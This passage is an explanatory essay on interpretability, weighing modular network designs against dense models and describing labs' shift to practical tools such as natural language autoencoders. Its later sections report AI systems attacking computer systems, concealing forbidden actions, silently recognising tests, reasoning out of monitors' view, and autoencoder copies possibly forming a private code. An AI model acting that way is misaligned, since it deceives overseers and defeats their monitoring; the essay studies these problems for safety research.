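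This argument shows that a capable model must contain a lot of knowledge, but that knowledge can still be well organised. The two skull networks and OpenAI's sparse transformers are small, but they are counterexamples to the claim that structure has almost nothing to do with readability. Even some researchers who see no future in readable designs object to that claim, because superposition and misleading patterns make networks harder to study than their subject matter requires.

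The historical evidence is also less decisive than it looks. Evolution didn't select brains for being easy to interpret, so their structure doesn't show what a designer with that aim could build. In chess, programmers wrote fairly successful rules for judging positions, which neural networks later replaced. This shows that the readable rules were slower to improve, but it doesn't establish that they had reached their limit.

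A modular system can still use neural networks. Engineers could put large matrices inside the parts and keep the connections between parts fixed. Similarly, the brain's long-range wiring is mostly in place before birth, which is why the visual cortex is at the back of everyone's head. Some defenders of dense networks accept this and agree that it would help to train a world model, which predicts what will happen, separately from a value function, which scores how good that outcome would be. They still expect modularity to have limits, because the most intelligent animals seem to have more general-purpose brain tissue. Others dispute how general-purpose that tissue is.

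In one thought experiment, a large team of programmers writes a chatbot in clean, well-commented code, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a rhyme checker and a long list of facts. Changing "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" would add penguins to its poems about Canada and remove them from those about Antarctica. People could never write all this code by hand, but perhaps an algorithm could generate it.

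If interpretability can succeed, something like this program can exist, because a complete explanation of a chatbot would amount to one. But it may be impossible to find without first training a dense network. For example, a layer of 30 ReLU neurons can be rewritten as a decision tree that tests whether each neuron is on, but the tree may need up to 2³⁰ endpoints, or about a billion. An algorithm that builds trees directly from data would have little chance of finding it. Poggio similarly expects gradient descent to need a dense network to reach a sparse solution. "Probably not possible" is therefore too strong a claim about whether such a program could exist, but it is a fair one about whether anyone can now train one at full scale with parts as readable as those in OpenAI's small models.

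### The objection from complex systems

A system could have readable parts and still behave in ways those parts don't explain. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI models are complex systems, in which many weak connections produce behaviour that no component has on its own. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another, because too many small influences contributed.

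The article also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, while the largest models take up terabytes. If a kilobyte could describe everything a model does, a far smaller model would probably have done the same job.

The weather example also supports the other side. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because temperature, pressure and wind summarise them well enough to predict what comes next. This coarse-graining works because of how air behaves. A dense network may have no equally good summaries, which gives someone who wants to study AI from the top down a reason to build models that have them. The argument about length also depends on one person having to grasp the whole model at once. The bank's inspector needs a short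 answer about ethnicity, and can get it without a short description of everything else the system does.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates. Sparse autoencoders list the active features at every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of entries. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried averaging a model's activations over each whole message and finding features of the average. In one message, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The strongest token-level features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the average concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is far more useful to an inspector.

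A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, which often recorded particular words. The second test matters more for an inspector looking for one dangerous phrase. Modular structure doesn't remove this trade-off, although it would let the inspector go back from a summary to the parts beneath it.

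AI Frontiers also relies on the record of interpretability research, whose returns it calls "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, for example, highlight the areas of an image that supposedly led to a decision, but some maps barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network. Researchers studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task, and those neurons explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. These are failures to explain finished dense networks, so they are weak evidence against building different kinds of networks. The claim about returns is also out of date, because developers now use interpretability tools to audit models before release.

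### Harmful behaviour from harmless parts

A third objection applies even if every part works exactly as described. In the bank's system, one part might record the postcode, another the language of the form, and a third the employer's name. Each has a legitimate use, and none estimates ethnicity. If the decision group combines all three, it may reject applicants from one community even though no individual part is faulty.

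Checking pairs can miss this problem, because it may appear only when all three parts contribute. The next table therefore also counts every combination of two or more parts. For separate groups, it counts combinations of parts within each group and combinations of whole groups.

| Arrangement of 20 parts | Pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Any part can affect any other | 190 | 1,048,555 |
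| Four separate groups of five | 46 | 115 |
| Two of the groups joined by a known connection | 68 | 1,069 |

Modular structure is even more valuable for larger combinations than for pairs, which is the best reply to the objection. The inspector could study 115 combinations in detail in a few weeks, but nobody could do that for a million. The inspector can also test the interface directly by training a classifier to predict ethnicity from everything the decision group receives. If the classifier does no better than chance, the group probably lacks the information, though a better classifier might still find it.

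The classifier will probably succeed to some extent, because income and debts differ between communities. The inspector then has to decide whether the system uses these figures fairly, and can't determine that from its structure.

The same difficulty affects the proposal to separate a world model from a value function. A system can have a harmless goal and pursue it in a harmful way because of a strange belief. If the bank's system aims only to approve loans that people will repay, but its world model wrongly predicts that nobody in one district repays, it will reject the whole district, and an inspector who read only the goal would approve the system. Some people would accept an unreadable world model as long as they could read the values, since a very capable system will know things that its makers don't, but they could miss errors of this kind.

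### A laptop that a team built, or one that fell from the sky

Daniel Filan proposes in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* that people should learn to understand AI systems well enough to "filter" out the dangerous ones before anyone deploys them. Filan wants developers to understand the mechanisms of their own systems. One way to make that easier is to train networks to be modular. In the discussion of the proposal, people disagreed about whether a laptop is an encouraging example.

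A laptop's makers understand how it works, even though no one understands all of it at once, because they understand each component and describe larger components in terms of smaller ones. If that is enough for laptops, a neural network's size alone is not a reason to give up trying to understand it.

The sceptical reply is that engineers understand laptops because they developed them over many years, with each generation building on components they already knew. AI developers could likewise train small modules, study them, and use them to build larger ones, but this would probably be too slow to compete with training everything together. Training a whole network with a penalty that favours modularity produces something more like a laptop found by people who had never built one. Its layout may be tidy, but no one knows what the components are for.

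In most of the modular networks trained so far, researchers didn't choose what each module would do. OpenAI limited the number of weights but didn't choose the circuits, and EMO's training rule created pools of experts but didn't specify their subjects. Steerling is a partial exception, because its designers chose a quarter of its concepts in advance. Even when nobody has chosen the modules' functions, a modular network would be much easier to study than one without clear modules. People in the discussion suggested a compromise: train a moderately capable network all at once, work out what its modules do, and reuse them in training a more capable one. Developers would then already understand some of the new network's parts, provided that the modules kept their functions.

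Similarly, in computer security, engineers usually make a complex program secure by restricting how people write it, because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is much harder. A programmer can easily write a loop that is certain to stop, such as one that counts down from ten, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. A training method that could produce only checkable structures would have the same advantage. Existing penalties make modular structure more likely but don't rule out exceptions, and a single hidden connection is enough to undo the saving in the 20-part example.

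Inspection also has to remain practical as models grow. If a developer doubles the bank's system to 40 parts and any two can interact, the number of pairs roughly quadruples, from 190 to 780. With groups of five, it rises from 46 to 108. If inspection became harder faster than models grew, it would take an increasing share of each developer's effort, and competitors who skipped it would gain an advantage. A filter might also have to return "don't know" for many systems. Its value would then depend on whether developers treated that result as a reason not to deploy.

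### What the laboratories are doing instead

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained the team's change of direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now measures its progress on test tasks that stand in for safety problems in today's models. One example that influenced Nanda was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect it was being tested.

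Modular designs try to provide from the start something close to the full decomposition that Anthropic's team used to aim for. Lindsey gives two practical reasons the team moved to nearer-term safety work. The first is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident. The second is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning could miss more.

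One of the new tools translates a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. The first describes in words the activations at one point in the original model. The second tries to reconstruct those activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about what the model was representing.

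Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had to confirm these findings by other methods because the training doesn't directly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, using odd word choices to carry information that a person could not read. The descriptions are also not part of the original model's computation, so correcting a false one would change nothing in the model, whereas changing a concept in a strict concept bottleneck changes the answer.

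Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but that translating its internals into text is proving workable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

This probably reduces the demand for modular designs from the companies best able to train large ones. Developers have to adopt most of these designs before or during training, and may have to accept a less capable or more expensive model. The translation tools work on dense models that already exist, so a team that wants results within 18 months has little reason to wait for a new architecture. OpenAI trained its sparse transformers to be readable, but they are small.

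Cammarata also weakens the demand. In the original InceptionV1, an image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were readable. In a version with the same size and training data, but with changes that engineers had devised only to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of those neurons were readable. Dense and mixture-of-experts language models also seemed about equally readable. If these results hold up, ordinary improvements in training may make neurons readable without any special design. The inspector would still need to know how the neurons work together, and InceptionV1 is much simpler than a chatbot.

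Laboratories could still use smaller modular models as test cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their tool's descriptions against other methods that can also be wrong. In a model whose parts have known functions, researchers could check a description against the computation itself. A model built for this purpose wouldn't have to compete with the best chatbots, so its cost would matter much less.
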